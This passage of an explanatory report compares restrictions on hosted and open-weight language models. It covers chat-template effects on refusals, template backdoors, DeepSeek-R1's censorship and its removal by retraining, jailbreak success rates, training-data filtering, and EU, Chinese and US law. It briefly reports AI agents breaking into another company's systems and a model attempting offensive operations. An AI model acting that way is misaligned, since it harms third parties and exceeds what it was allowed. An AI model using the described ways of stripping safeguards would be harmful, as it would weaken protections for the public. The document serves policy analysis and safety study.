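| Gemma 2, 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

Distilling with the chat template also made the models better at ordinary tasks, so developers have a reason to use it. The researchers attribute the damage mainly to the small model's use of the template, but their figures suggest that using it on both models matters more. Harmful requests succeeded 18.3% of the time when only the small Gemma model used the template, 16.9% when only its teacher did, and 51.4% when both did.

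Attempts to repair a damaged model run into the same problem. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) tested an existing repair method on Llama 2. Harmful requests succeeded 3.1% of the time when the defender used the model's own template and 46.3% when the defender used plain text. With Llama 2's own template, the paper's new method kept the rate at or below 2.4%, whichever template the attacker had used to damage the model.

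None of these experiments used gpt-oss, and most used models far smaller than today's best. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to reason about safety policies before answering, which might make its refusals less dependent on the format. But that training used the Harmony format, so some dependence is likely.

### What a user loses without the template

Dropping the template makes a model less capable. Llama 2 lost about an eighth of its benchmark score without its template, and Kimi K2 lost most of its tool calls when vLLM left out part of the format.

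The only penalty the format itself imposes is a loss of ability when it is used incorrectly. A user can easily avoid this by keeping Harmony's markers, roles and channels exactly as OpenAI designed them, and can still write anything in the system message. The penalty gives people a reason to use the format correctly, which suits OpenAI, but not to follow OpenAI's policies.

### Templates at hosts

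Many people use gpt-oss through a host that applies the template for them. Their requests again pass through a server, but the host decides what that server enforces.

Some hosts let the customer make this decision. Amazon's Bedrock platform lets customers upload their own model and its chat template. AWS's *Handling Custom Chat Templates and Tokenizers* describes two ways to use such a model. The customer can send a list of messages, which Bedrock formats with the uploaded template, or format the whole conversation and send it as finished text, which leaves Amazon no role labels to check. AWS warns that a faulty template can cause poor performance, unexpected output or failures, a concern about quality like the one in OpenAI's advice on Harmony.

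Even the sample template in Amazon's documentation reflects a small choice about content, since it inserts "You are a helpful assistant" unless the customer has written a system message.

Hosts also make mistakes, and the official files contained errors. Soon after the release, users on Hugging Face compared the published gpt-oss template with OpenAI's guide to Harmony. They found that the template treated any text before a tool call as private reasoning, so an app could hide a plan that the model had written for the user. The settings also omitted a stop signal, so the model kept writing after it had called a tool. One user reported that the template ended earlier answers with the wrong marker, but an OpenAI employee replied that the template was right and the guide was wrong.

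Such errors affect safety as well as quality, because a host that confuses the channels in the other direction would show users the unfiltered reasoning that OpenAI told developers to withhold. When a correction is released, each host and each person with a copy of gpt-oss also has to notice it and install it.

People who download a template from someone other than the model's maker take a further risk. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, 2026) showed that a redistributed template can carry hidden instructions that take effect only when certain phrases appear.

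## DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro: restrictions that remain in published weights

A user who downloads a model can quickly replace its template, but the download still includes whatever the provider trained into the weights. DeepSeek-R1 is a good model for studying how much the weights restrict, because the Chinese company DeepSeek released it in January 2025 both as a hosted service and as a download, and it restricts subjects that many users outside China want to discuss. For example, R1 usually refuses to answer questions about the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989.

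### Answers that the server takes back

Fortune (2025) reported that when someone asked the hosted R1 about China's suppression of the Uyghur minority, it wrote paragraphs about human rights violations, which a stock message then replaced. So something other than the model withdrew the answer. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), DeepSeek's app surrounds the model with filters that monitor prompts and answers and can interrupt or overwrite a response. These filters run on DeepSeek's server, so people who download R1 don't get them.

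Fortune found the censorship far less consistent in small versions of R1 running on a user's own computer, but those are different models, which DeepSeek distilled from R1. The best comparison of one model run locally and on the web involves QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) ran it locally on 10,030 politically sensitive questions, and it clearly refused only 13. The same model was much stricter on Alibaba's own web chatbot. More generally, they found that the web chatbots censored many prompts that the local models answered.

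Some providers seem to filter prompts before the model runs. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on questions about Taiwan's sovereignty, and sensitive prompts to Alibaba's Qwen3 Max returned error 400. A model doesn't produce error codes, so a check on the server probably stopped those requests.

### What R1's weights contain

Naseh and colleagues wanted to study the restrictions in R1 itself, and to separate them from refusals that nearly every model shares, such as refusing to help with a bomb. They call a refusal "local censorship" if R1 restricts a subject that other companies' models discuss. They collected examples in four steps:

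1. They drew up a list of 96 sensitive subjects, using an archive of 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet.
2. They gathered questions on these subjects from Reddit and Twitter and had GPT-4o write more.
3. They removed every question that any of three American models flagged as harmful.
4. They put the rest to R1 and kept the 10,030 that it censored.

R1 normally reasons before it answers, but on these questions it left the reasoning empty. In 97.3% of cases it gave a stock statement favourable to China, and in the rest it refused to answer.

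To measure how often R1 censors, the researchers asked it 30 new questions on each of the 96 subjects, because they had kept only censored questions in the set of 10,030. R1 censored more than 90% of the new questions on 86 subjects, including all 30 on 66 of them. The lowest rate was 67%, for the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign of forced industrialisation. The downloadable model therefore censors nearly all direct questions in English on these subjects.

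R1's censorship is also narrow. The model summarised and translated sensitive articles without any sign of censorship. When the researchers translated the 10,030 questions, R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. A model that had never learned about these events would fail in every language and on every task, so R1 had evidently learned about them and had also learned to censor its answers to a certain kind of question.

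DeepSeek's other models censored far fewer of the same questions. The rate was 13.4% for DeepSeek-V3, the general model DeepSeek used to make R1, and 0.3% or less for the six distilled models. These comparisons exaggerate the differences somewhat, because the researchers chose the questions based on how R1 reacted to them. But they suggest that the restriction came mostly from a late stage of R1's training and that distillation largely did not pass it on.

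A developer can pass this censorship on to another model with very little data. Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary training examples and trained a small Qwen model on the mixture. The model gave censored answers to 191 of 200 other questions about Taiwan, while its scores in mathematics and science barely changed. It also began to censor other subjects related to China and sometimes skipped its reasoning on unrelated science questions.

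### American tests and later Chinese models

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared R1, an updated R1 and DeepSeek V3.1 with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The political part used 190 open-ended questions in English and Chinese, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

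The underlying rates were fairly low. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports 5% for V3.1 in English and 12% in Chinese, against 2–3% for the American models. These rates measure how often a model repeats a narrative, so they exclude the refusals that R1dacted counts. The center also had a political stake in the result, and the announcement quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying that "American AI dominates". The numbers are still plausible in light of the independent studies.

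In the same evaluation, the updated R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak, while the American models complied with 8%. Two of the American models, GPT-5 and Opus 4, are available only as hosted services, so some of that gap may come from checks on their servers. Still, R1's 94% rate leaves little doubt that the refusals in its weights offered almost no protection against this jailbreak.

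NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that Moonshot's open-weight model from November 2025 agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when questioned in Chinese, much like the updated R1, but only 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. These figures can't be compared with those for V3.1 because NIST had since expanded its set of questions.

In the 2026 article *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 political questions, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time (DeepSeek about 36%), and the five American models refused less than 3% of the time. The gap was much smaller on less sensitive questions, so weaker technology can't explain most of it. Pan and Xu suspect that China's rules on AI content are the cause. Consistent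 with this, the Chinese model with the fewest refusals was the only one released before the rules took effect in August 2023, but that is a single model, and they warn that their study doesn't prove the cause.

The researchers also counted completely wrong answers, which DeepSeek gave about 22% of the time and the American models gave 6–10% of the time. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist. Someone who removes a model's refusals might still get false answers like this.

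*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) tested ten models from the United States, China and the open-weight community with a cleaner design, keeping each request the same and changing only whether the activity took place in China, abroad or in a fictional country. Chinese models refused substantially more often when the activity concerned China, and the gap appeared among open-weight models too. Chinese models were also more likely to refuse requests that could mobilise people, even for a peaceful event in support of the government. The strictest models' restrictions were not the hardest to bypass.

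### How Perplexity retrained R1

In February 2025, about a month after R1 came out, the American AI search company Perplexity published a version without the political restrictions. Its staff had identified around 300 censored subjects and trained R1 further on 40,000 prompts about them in several languages.

Perplexity's *R1 1776*, the page that accompanies the weights, reports that the company tested the new model for evasive or sanitised answers with more than 1,000 questions, using human annotators and language models as judges. It also reports that the model performed "on par" with R1 in mathematics and reasoning. Naseh and colleagues later asked the model their 10,030 questions and found no censored answers.

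R1 1776 may be less accurate than the original R1. The researchers had also found a way to get the original to answer 97.9% of the questions by changing the input, without retraining. They asked two OpenAI models whether the original R1 or R1 1776 had answered each of 600 questions more accurately. GPT-4.1 chose the original in 58% of cases, and o3 did so in 62.5%. In one example, R1 1776 wrote that the dissident Qin Yongmin had been a student leader at Tiananmen in 1989, which GPT-4.1 judged to be false. This evidence is only moderate, because the researchers were comparing Perplexity's work with their own method and a language model is an imperfect judge of obscure Chinese history. Perplexity's mathematics tests would not have revealed a problem of this kind.

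The 97.9% figure matters more for anyone who hopes to restrict a published model. DeepSeek had trained R1 to withhold answers that the original weights still contained, and whoever controls the input could retrieve them.

Perplexity's retraining also appears to have suppressed the old refusals without erasing them, since storing the model's weights at lower numerical precision brought them back. People often compress models this way to run them on cheaper hardware. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) compared a 16-bit copy of the 70-billion-parameter R1 1776 with a copy compressed to 8 bits. The 8-bit copy refused ten groups of topics, including Tiananmen, and the 16-bit copy refused none of them. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's own API had been serving a compressed version, and Perplexity fixed the problem by April 8, 2025.

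About a month after R1's release, a company had retrained it to remove the political restrictions in its weights. Retraining a model with 671 billion parameters is expensive, beyond most university budgets according to Naseh and colleagues, but only one group has to pay for it because others can download the result. At one point the retrained model, R1 1776, had 57,030 downloads in a month. Other groups have removed much of R1's censorship by editing or compressing the weights, as *Six misconceptions about large language models* describes.

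Most people who download a model probably never look for a modified version. NIST reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025. A company that builds a homework helper on R1 may not think to test it on Chinese history. A default restriction can therefore influence what most users read, even though anyone could remove it. It does little to stop the few people who want to build a weapon, because they will look for a way around it.

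### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A provider could instead try to publish a model that never learned the dangerous material, so that changing the input or briefly retraining the model would not uncover hidden answers.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by filtering text about biological threats out of the training data and training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The models trained on filtered data did much worse on proxy questions for dangerous biological knowledge, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities.

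The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much fine-tuning as safeguards added after training could withstand in the same comparison. Earlier safeguards of that type had often failed within a few dozen steps, and Llama 2's refusals collapsed after six steps in Qi and colleagues' experiment.

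10,000 steps sounds like a lot, but the models were small. A common rule of thumb puts the computation for training at six operations per parameter per token, so the longest attack took roughly

$$6 \times (6.9 \times 10^{9}) \times (3 \times 10^{8}) \approx 1.2 \times 10^{19} \text{ operations}$$

A single data-centre processor that manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second would finish in about nine hours. The attacker that OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss had at least a million dollars for computing, but would also need suitable text and the expertise to choose it. *Deep Ignorance* is good evidence that filtering works better than trained-in refusals, but it doesn't show that filtering would stop such an attacker.

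Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone supplies with the request, for example through a search tool. This matters more now than in 2025 because so many models work as agents that look things up. The researchers therefore recommend filtering as one defence among several. A provider also has to choose filtering before training starts and can't apply it to a model it already has.

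### Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot has since tried something similar on Kimi K3.1 Pro, a commercial model about 400 times larger, with nearly 3 trillion parameters. It released the model on October 23, 2026, and published the weights in November. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from training so that the release wouldn't push the limits of what freely available models can do. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) connects the decision to growing concern that autonomous AI could make hacking easier.

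Moonshot also trained a version without the cuts, which shows what effect they had. The company's in-house test measures the share of tasks in which a model exploits a real software flaw.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, also open-weight | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. They also kept K3.1 Pro below DeepSeek's model, which the uncut version would have clearly beaten, so Moonshot achieved its modest goal on this test.

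But K3.1 Pro is still far better at hacking than K3. Without the cuts, its score would have been 57.2 points higher than K3's. The cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth. An attacker needs only one working exploit, so a model that solves four out of five tasks is nearly as useful to them as one that solves nine out of ten.

Outside tests make the result look worse. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), used three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5, and AISI calls it the first open-weight model to reach that level. Neither model completed the hardest range. The US government had restricted access to Mythos 5 in June, but by November people anywhere could download a model that matched it on these ranges, with the cuts already in place.

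AISI's finding is consistent with Moonshot's figures, because Moonshot tested individual flaws, while a range tests the ability to sustain a long attack. The uncut version might also have done better on the ranges.

Filtering probably achieved less here than in *Deep Ignorance* for two reasons. First, the *Deep Ignorance* models were trained from scratch, whereas Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further. K3 could already hack to some extent, so filtering could only limit what the model learned from then on. Second, hacking depends heavily on general programming ability, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* advertises major advances in coding. The model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, less than a point behind Claude Opus 5.5. Unlike knowledge of pathogens, an understanding of how software breaks is necessary for fixing software, so a company can't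 remove it from a model it sells for that purpose.

K3.1 Pro's predecessor, K3, had safeguards, but they did not prevent it from attempting offensive operations in joint tests by the British and American institutes, which NIST published. Moonshot's figures don't show how much further training it would take to restore what the cuts removed, which would be the best test of whether the cuts last.

### The price of undoing each restriction

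| Restriction | After someone downloads the weights | What it takes to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on the provider's server | Gone | Nothing |
| Refusal trained into the model | Still there by default | A changed input, or one group's retraining that everyone else can download |
| Specialist knowledge left out from the start | Still missing | Suitable text and more training than the tests covered, or supplying the information with each request |
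| Hacking material left out of later training | Still missing, but most of the ability remains | Unknown, and many attackers wouldn't need to |

Leaving knowledge out of a model is the longest-lasting of these restrictions, and the only one a provider can't lift for people with a good reason. OpenAI can verify a security tester and reduce refusals for that customer, but someone who downloads K3.1 Pro to defend a hospital's network gets a model with the same gaps as an attacker's and has nobody to ask for an exception.

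## How law treats API access and published weights

A provider that publishes a model's weights can no longer make exceptions or withdraw the model. Lawmakers therefore have to decide whether the same rules should apply to API access and published weights, and so far the EU, China and the United States have decided differently.

### The case for controlled access

The standard argument for keeping models behind an API comes from *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022). Model weights are information, but a computer can also run them as a tool. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information they would need to change it. Shevlane called this structured access. It combines use controls, which determine who may use the model and for what, with controls that stop people from removing those limits by retraining or copying the model.

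Publishing only part of the information doesn't work nearly as well. Microsoft's researchers once released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the code that produces its text, because its answers were often offensive. Anyone who found a substitute for the missing code could use the full chatbot, including its offensive answers, while everyone else couldn't use it at all. If a model turns out to be more dangerous than expected, the publisher also can't take the information back, and recipients can pass it on.

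An API lets a developer restrict a model more selectively. A developer who doesn't want a model to diagnose patients could remove medical text from its training data. With an API, the developer could instead vet customers and turn away those who want a diagnostic tool, leaving the medical knowledge available to everyone else.

Shevlane also described an early use of a prompt format to enforce policy. OpenAI didn't want developers to build open-ended chatbots on its GPT-3 model, but would probably have accepted one that answered only mathematics questions. The developer could insert each user's question into a fixed text with sample answers, including a refusal to answer a question about an election. OpenAI could watch the prompts and notice if the developer later widened the chatbot's purpose. The fixed text is much like the cooking app's system prompt and has the same weakness.

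Shevlane had several replies to the objection that structured access gives AI companies too much power. Governments can regulate access, just as they forbid shops to sell alcohol to children. Open release lets people use a model as they like but gives them no say in how others use it. It also may not help the weak, since an employee who downloads surveillance software can't use it on the boss. The reply about regulation is the strongest, but it depends on governments having good rules, and the American order against Claude Fable 5 came by private letter.

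### The case for open weights

A hospital that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send patients' records to anyone. It also can't lose the model overnight, as Fable 5's customers did, or find that an update has removed a feature it relied on. This independence matters most to people outside the provider's country, who have little influence over the government that can give the provider orders.

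Open weights also help competition. Several hosts can sell access to the same model and compete on price, and a new company can build on it without asking a rival's permission. Anthropic, by contrast, blocks some requests that would help customers develop competing models.

Research may be the strongest argument for publishing weights. Qi and colleagues could measure how shallow safety training was in Llama 2 and Gemma because they had the weights, and outsiders can't repeat that measurement on Claude. Shevlane accepted that researchers benefit from open release and hoped that APIs would eventually let approved researchers examine a model's internals. But in one respect APIs now reveal less, since OpenAI has stopped returning token probabilities for its GPT-5 models.

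The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because each is strongest for different models. Most models can't help anyone cause a catastrophe, so the benefits of publishing them easily outweigh the risks. The case for control is much stronger for models whose misuse could kill many people in a single incident.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration took roughly this view in its July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. It found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and advised the government to monitor the risks and prepare to act. That conclusion concerned much weaker models than Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can now download. But it still makes sense to compare the risk of a published model with what people could already do without it, as the agency did.

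### The EU's duties for model providers

The EU's AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, as the European Commission (2025) notes in its guidelines on the law. It covers hosted and published models alike. The European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* explains that a model usually counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The provider of such a model has four main duties, according to the European Commission's *Article 53*:

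1. Keep technical documentation for the authorities.
2. Give companies that build on the model the information they need to use it properly and comply with the law.
3. Have a policy for complying with copyright law.
4. Publish a summary of the training data.

A provider is exempt from the first two requirements if it releases the model's weights, along with information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model. gpt-oss has such a licence, Apache 2.0. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that a provider loses the exemption if it charges for the model, even if only for commercial use.

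The exemption also ends if the model poses systemic risk, which broadly means a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. By the usual rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per token, a model with 70 billion parameters would fall on either side of the line depending on its training data:

$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 6.3 \times 10^{24} \quad \text{(15 trillion tokens)}$$

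$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (3 \times 10^{13}) \approx 1.3 \times 10^{25} \quad \text{(30 trillion tokens)}$$

If both models had open licences, the provider of the first would be exempt from the documentation duties. The provider of the second would have to meet all four duties and also assess and reduce the systemic risks. The Act therefore gives open weights an advantage for ordinary models but not for the most capable ones.

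### Filters and staged access in the Code of Practice

In July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice that explains how providers can meet these duties. Providers can also comply in other ways (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code, and Meta refused.

The Code's safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Its chairs expected it to cover 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's reproduction of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*. Signatories promise safeguards that take into account how they release the model and are strong enough to resist jailbreaks and attempts to retrain it. The table compares some of the chapter's examples with individual models and services.

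| Example in the Code | A similar measure | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro | The gaps remain, though further training may fill them |
| Filtering inputs and outputs | Claude Fable 5's classifiers | Only if whoever runs the model adds a filter |
| Training the model to refuse | gpt-oss | Until someone retrains the model |
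| Limiting API access to vetted users | OpenAI's Daybreak | No effect on people who have the weights |
| Giving others tools to reduce risk | gpt-oss-safeguard | Works for those who choose to use it |

The condition about release makes the Code more demanding for published models. A provider can count a filter on its own server as a safeguard for a hosted model, but not for a copy on someone else's computer. The Code doesn't forbid publication, though it suggests that a provider might withhold the weights at first.

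None of the examples is a rule about roles, prefill or edited conversations. Anthropic could perhaps present its ban on prefill as one of the "other emerging safety mitigations" that the chapter also allows.

Before releasing a model, signatories must send the Commission's AI Office a report that includes the system prompt, how the model should rank different instructions, and which topics it should refuse. The office can therefore read text that OpenAI's customers usually can't see, which would make it easier to check OpenAI's promise about objectivity. But OpenAI can use many versions of its system messages, and the chapter doesn't specify how many a provider must submit. The public gets a summary at most, without commercially sensitive details.

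A provider must update the report if its reasons for considering the model safe no longer hold. If a deliberate change to the model is the cause, the provider must update the report before releasing the change. Withdrawing prefill would probably not have required an update, because it made misuse harder. Bringing prefill back might require one, so under the Code the AI Office learns more about rules that a provider loosens than about rules it tightens.

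The chapter's requirements also depend on what other companies publish. Signatories must protect a model's weights from theft until they publish them, unless a more capable model is already available for download. As open-weight models improve, this duty will cover fewer hosted models. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks works in a similar way.

### The AI Office's powers since August 2026

Providers have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from August 2, 2026. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese financial news service Yicai, lists the relevant articles of the Act. Together they allow the following steps:

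1. The AI Office asks the provider for documents and information.
2. It evaluates the model, and can demand access to do so.
3. It may discuss possible measures with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding.
4. The Commission can ask the provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
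5. It can fine a provider that breaks the rules or doesn't carry out a requested measure.

The last two steps are stronger than "ask" suggests, because fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The 3% limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million.

So far the AI Office has mostly requested information. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it sent its first formal requests on August 24, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. In September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) writes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern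 mit Modell-Rückruf* that it is new for the Commission to publicly raise a recall in connection with specific incidents.

The office may not have enough staff to use its powers often. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The chairs of the Code's safety chapter had recommended 100 people for the office's AI safety unit.

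### Recalling weights that people have downloaded

A provider can withdraw a hosted model from the EU by refusing to serve customers there. It is unclear what the European Commission could achieve for published weights. Its power under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act covers withdrawing and recalling models, but the Act defines these terms only for AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots. Under *Article 3*, a withdrawal aims to stop a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. A recall aims to get a system back from the companies using it, take it out of service, or disable it.

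Suppose the Commission used these powers against an open-weight model, and applied the definitions for systems by analogy:

- **Withdrawal:** the provider could delete its own download page and ask sites such as Hugging Face to remove other copies. New users would have more trouble finding the model, but copies outside the EU would probably stay online.
- **Recall:** the provider could tell known customers to stop using the model. It usually doesn't know who else has downloaded it, and it can't disable their copies.

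The definitions cover measures "aiming to" achieve a result, so a provider might comply by making a serious attempt even if many copies survived. This reading is plausible, but the Commission doesn't appear to have ordered such a recall, and no court has settled the question.

A recall could still have some effect after a model's weights are published. Large companies would probably stop using the model because their lawyers would insist on it, and hosts that sell access in Europe might drop it. Private users and criminals would be the most likely to keep it. A recall would therefore have the most effect on the users who worry the Commission least, so the Commission's power to restrict a model matters much more before publication.

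### Who is responsible after someone changes a model

Someone who changes an open-weight model can become the provider of a new model under EU law. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this happens when the change uses more than one-third of the computing power used to train the original, and that most fine-tuning uses far less. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that companies making small changes shouldn't be "unduly burdened".

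Perplexity's retraining of DeepSeek-R1 shows how high this threshold is. DeepSeek had trained the underlying model on 14.8 trillion tokens, and Perplexity used 40,000 prompts. Even if each training example had been 10,000 tokens long, the share of the original training would have been about

$$\frac{40{,}000 \times 10{,}000}{14.8 \times 10^{12}} \approx 0.003\%$$

Perplexity could have repeated this training thousands of times without reaching the one-third threshold. Yet the training removed R1's political restrictions, and a similar effort could remove refusals about weapons. Computing power is easy to measure but is a poor indicator of how much a change affects safety.

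Editing a chat template or system prompt involves no model training, so it can't make anyone the provider of a model. It can still create other duties, because the Act has separate rules for AI systems. Suppose the cooking app's developer changes the system prompt to "Rank these job applicants" and sells the result to employers. The Act treats recruitment as a high-risk use, so the developer would become the provider of a high-risk system, even though the model is the same. The rules for high-risk systems of this kind apply from December 2027.

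| What someone changes | Provider of a new model? | Other possible responsibility in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Chat template or system prompt, same purpose | No | The ordinary duties for a product, if they offer one |
| System prompt, for a high-risk purpose | No | Duties of a high-risk system's provider, from December 2027 |
| Weights, with modest fine-tuning | No | The ordinary duties for a product, if they offer one |
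| Weights, using over one-third of the original computing power | Yes | Duties for the modification |

Someone who makes any of these changes at home for private use has hardly any duties under the Act, though criminal law still applies to what they do with the model. Businesses may also face compensation claims under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software in products sold after December 9, 2026. A company that substantially modifies such a product and sells it can be liable as its manufacturer, but courts will have to decide whether a new system prompt is a substantial modification.

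For models with systemic risk, much of the responsibility stays with the original provider. A provider that follows the Code must anticipate attempts to retrain the model and choose safeguards that can withstand them. For smaller open-weight models, often nobody has this duty, because the original provider doesn't have to assess systemic risk and the person who removed the refusals isn't a provider. This gap is acceptable as long as smaller models can't do much harm, but that will become less certain as they improve.

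### China's draft export controls

China's draft of October 16, 2026 treats API access and weights very differently. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban the export of 14 technologies and restrict another 26. Of these 40, 23 concern AI. The bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data and of agents that serve national defence. The draft would also ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

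China's proposed export controls would apply when a company deploys a restricted model overseas, but not when foreigners use the model through a website, an app or an API (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). A Chinese company could therefore run a restricted model on a server in China to answer a German customer's requests without an export licence, but would need one to install the model on a server in Germany.

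The draft would exempt technology that is already public through open releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for later open-source exports. In effect, it treats published weights as something a government can't recover, and concentrates on what companies haven't yet released.

Since the draft came out, companies have had to register some exports in advance. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites a state-media report that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing by October 22. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, so the process has evidently not ended open releases.

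Like structured access, the draft distinguishes between using a tool and possessing the information behind it. This distinction makes good sense as a way to keep technology in China but less sense as protection against hackers, because a foreign attacker could ask a hosted model to write malicious code without any export taking place. The provider's own filters and account checks would have to prevent that. The American order of June 2026, by contrast, treated a foreigner's remote use of Claude as an export.

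### American rules and proposals

The United States has no general federal law on access to AI models. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights. In May 2025 the department announced that it would rescind the rule.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 1, 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

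SB 53 makes little distinction between selling API access to a model and publishing its weights. A developer "deploys" a model by making it available for others to use, change or copy, so both count. Before doing either, the developer must publish a report that includes any general restrictions on the model's use. The law does treat weights separately for security, requiring large developers to explain how they protect unreleased weights. Unlike the EU's AI Act, it gives the state no power to recall a model.

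In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed stronger federal law, with mandatory risk assessments, tests by outsiders, evaluators inside the leading companies, and government power to block risky training. Under his proposal, a company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Most of these measures would apply while only the developer has the weights, so a government could stop a dangerous release before anyone downloaded the model. This would make them more useful for open-weight models than a power of recall. They would not affect models already published, or developers in countries without such a law.

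### Rules about outcomes, not input formats

None of these laws specifies which roles, markers or settings a provider's API must accept. The EU AI Act comes closest, but it only requires disclosure. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists what providers must tell companies that build on their models, including the "format of inputs and outputs", their maximum size and the acceptable use policy. OpenAI can probably meet this requirement by documenting the JSON messages its customers send, without revealing the chat template its server applies afterwards. The Act also protects trade secrets.

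Other EU rules prescribe a result and leave the method to the company. A chatbot's maker must ensure that people are told they are dealing with AI, which it could do with a notice on the screen or an instruction in the system prompt. Since December 2, 2026, the EU has banned AI systems for making sexual images of people without their consent. A provider could use training, filters or both to prevent its model from producing them. The Act does regulate the technical format of some outputs, by requiring AI-generated content to carry marks that a computer can detect, but it has no equivalent rule for inputs.

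It is sensible for the law not to specify input formats, because a law that required a particular chat template would be out of date within months. But this leaves providers free to change their formats for safety or commercial reasons, or both, without explaining which. Anthropic, for example, didn't need anyone's approval to reject prefill or edited conversations.

### What customers can do when a format rule changes

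A company in the EU that builds on a hosted model has a right to up-to-date documentation. If Anthropic changed its API without updating its documentation, the cooking app's developer could complain to the AI Office. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes the office's dedicated channel for such complaints. A complaint must allege a breach of the AI Act. Anthropic documented the end of prefill in its release notes, so a developer who merely disagreed with the decision would have little to complain about under the Act.

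The Act doesn't require notice before such a change or an appeal afterwards. The developer may have contractual rights, but providers usually write the contracts and keep the power to change their services. Anthropic was largely free to choose how it made its changes, and phasing in its check on edited conversations was much more considerate than withdrawing prefill abruptly.

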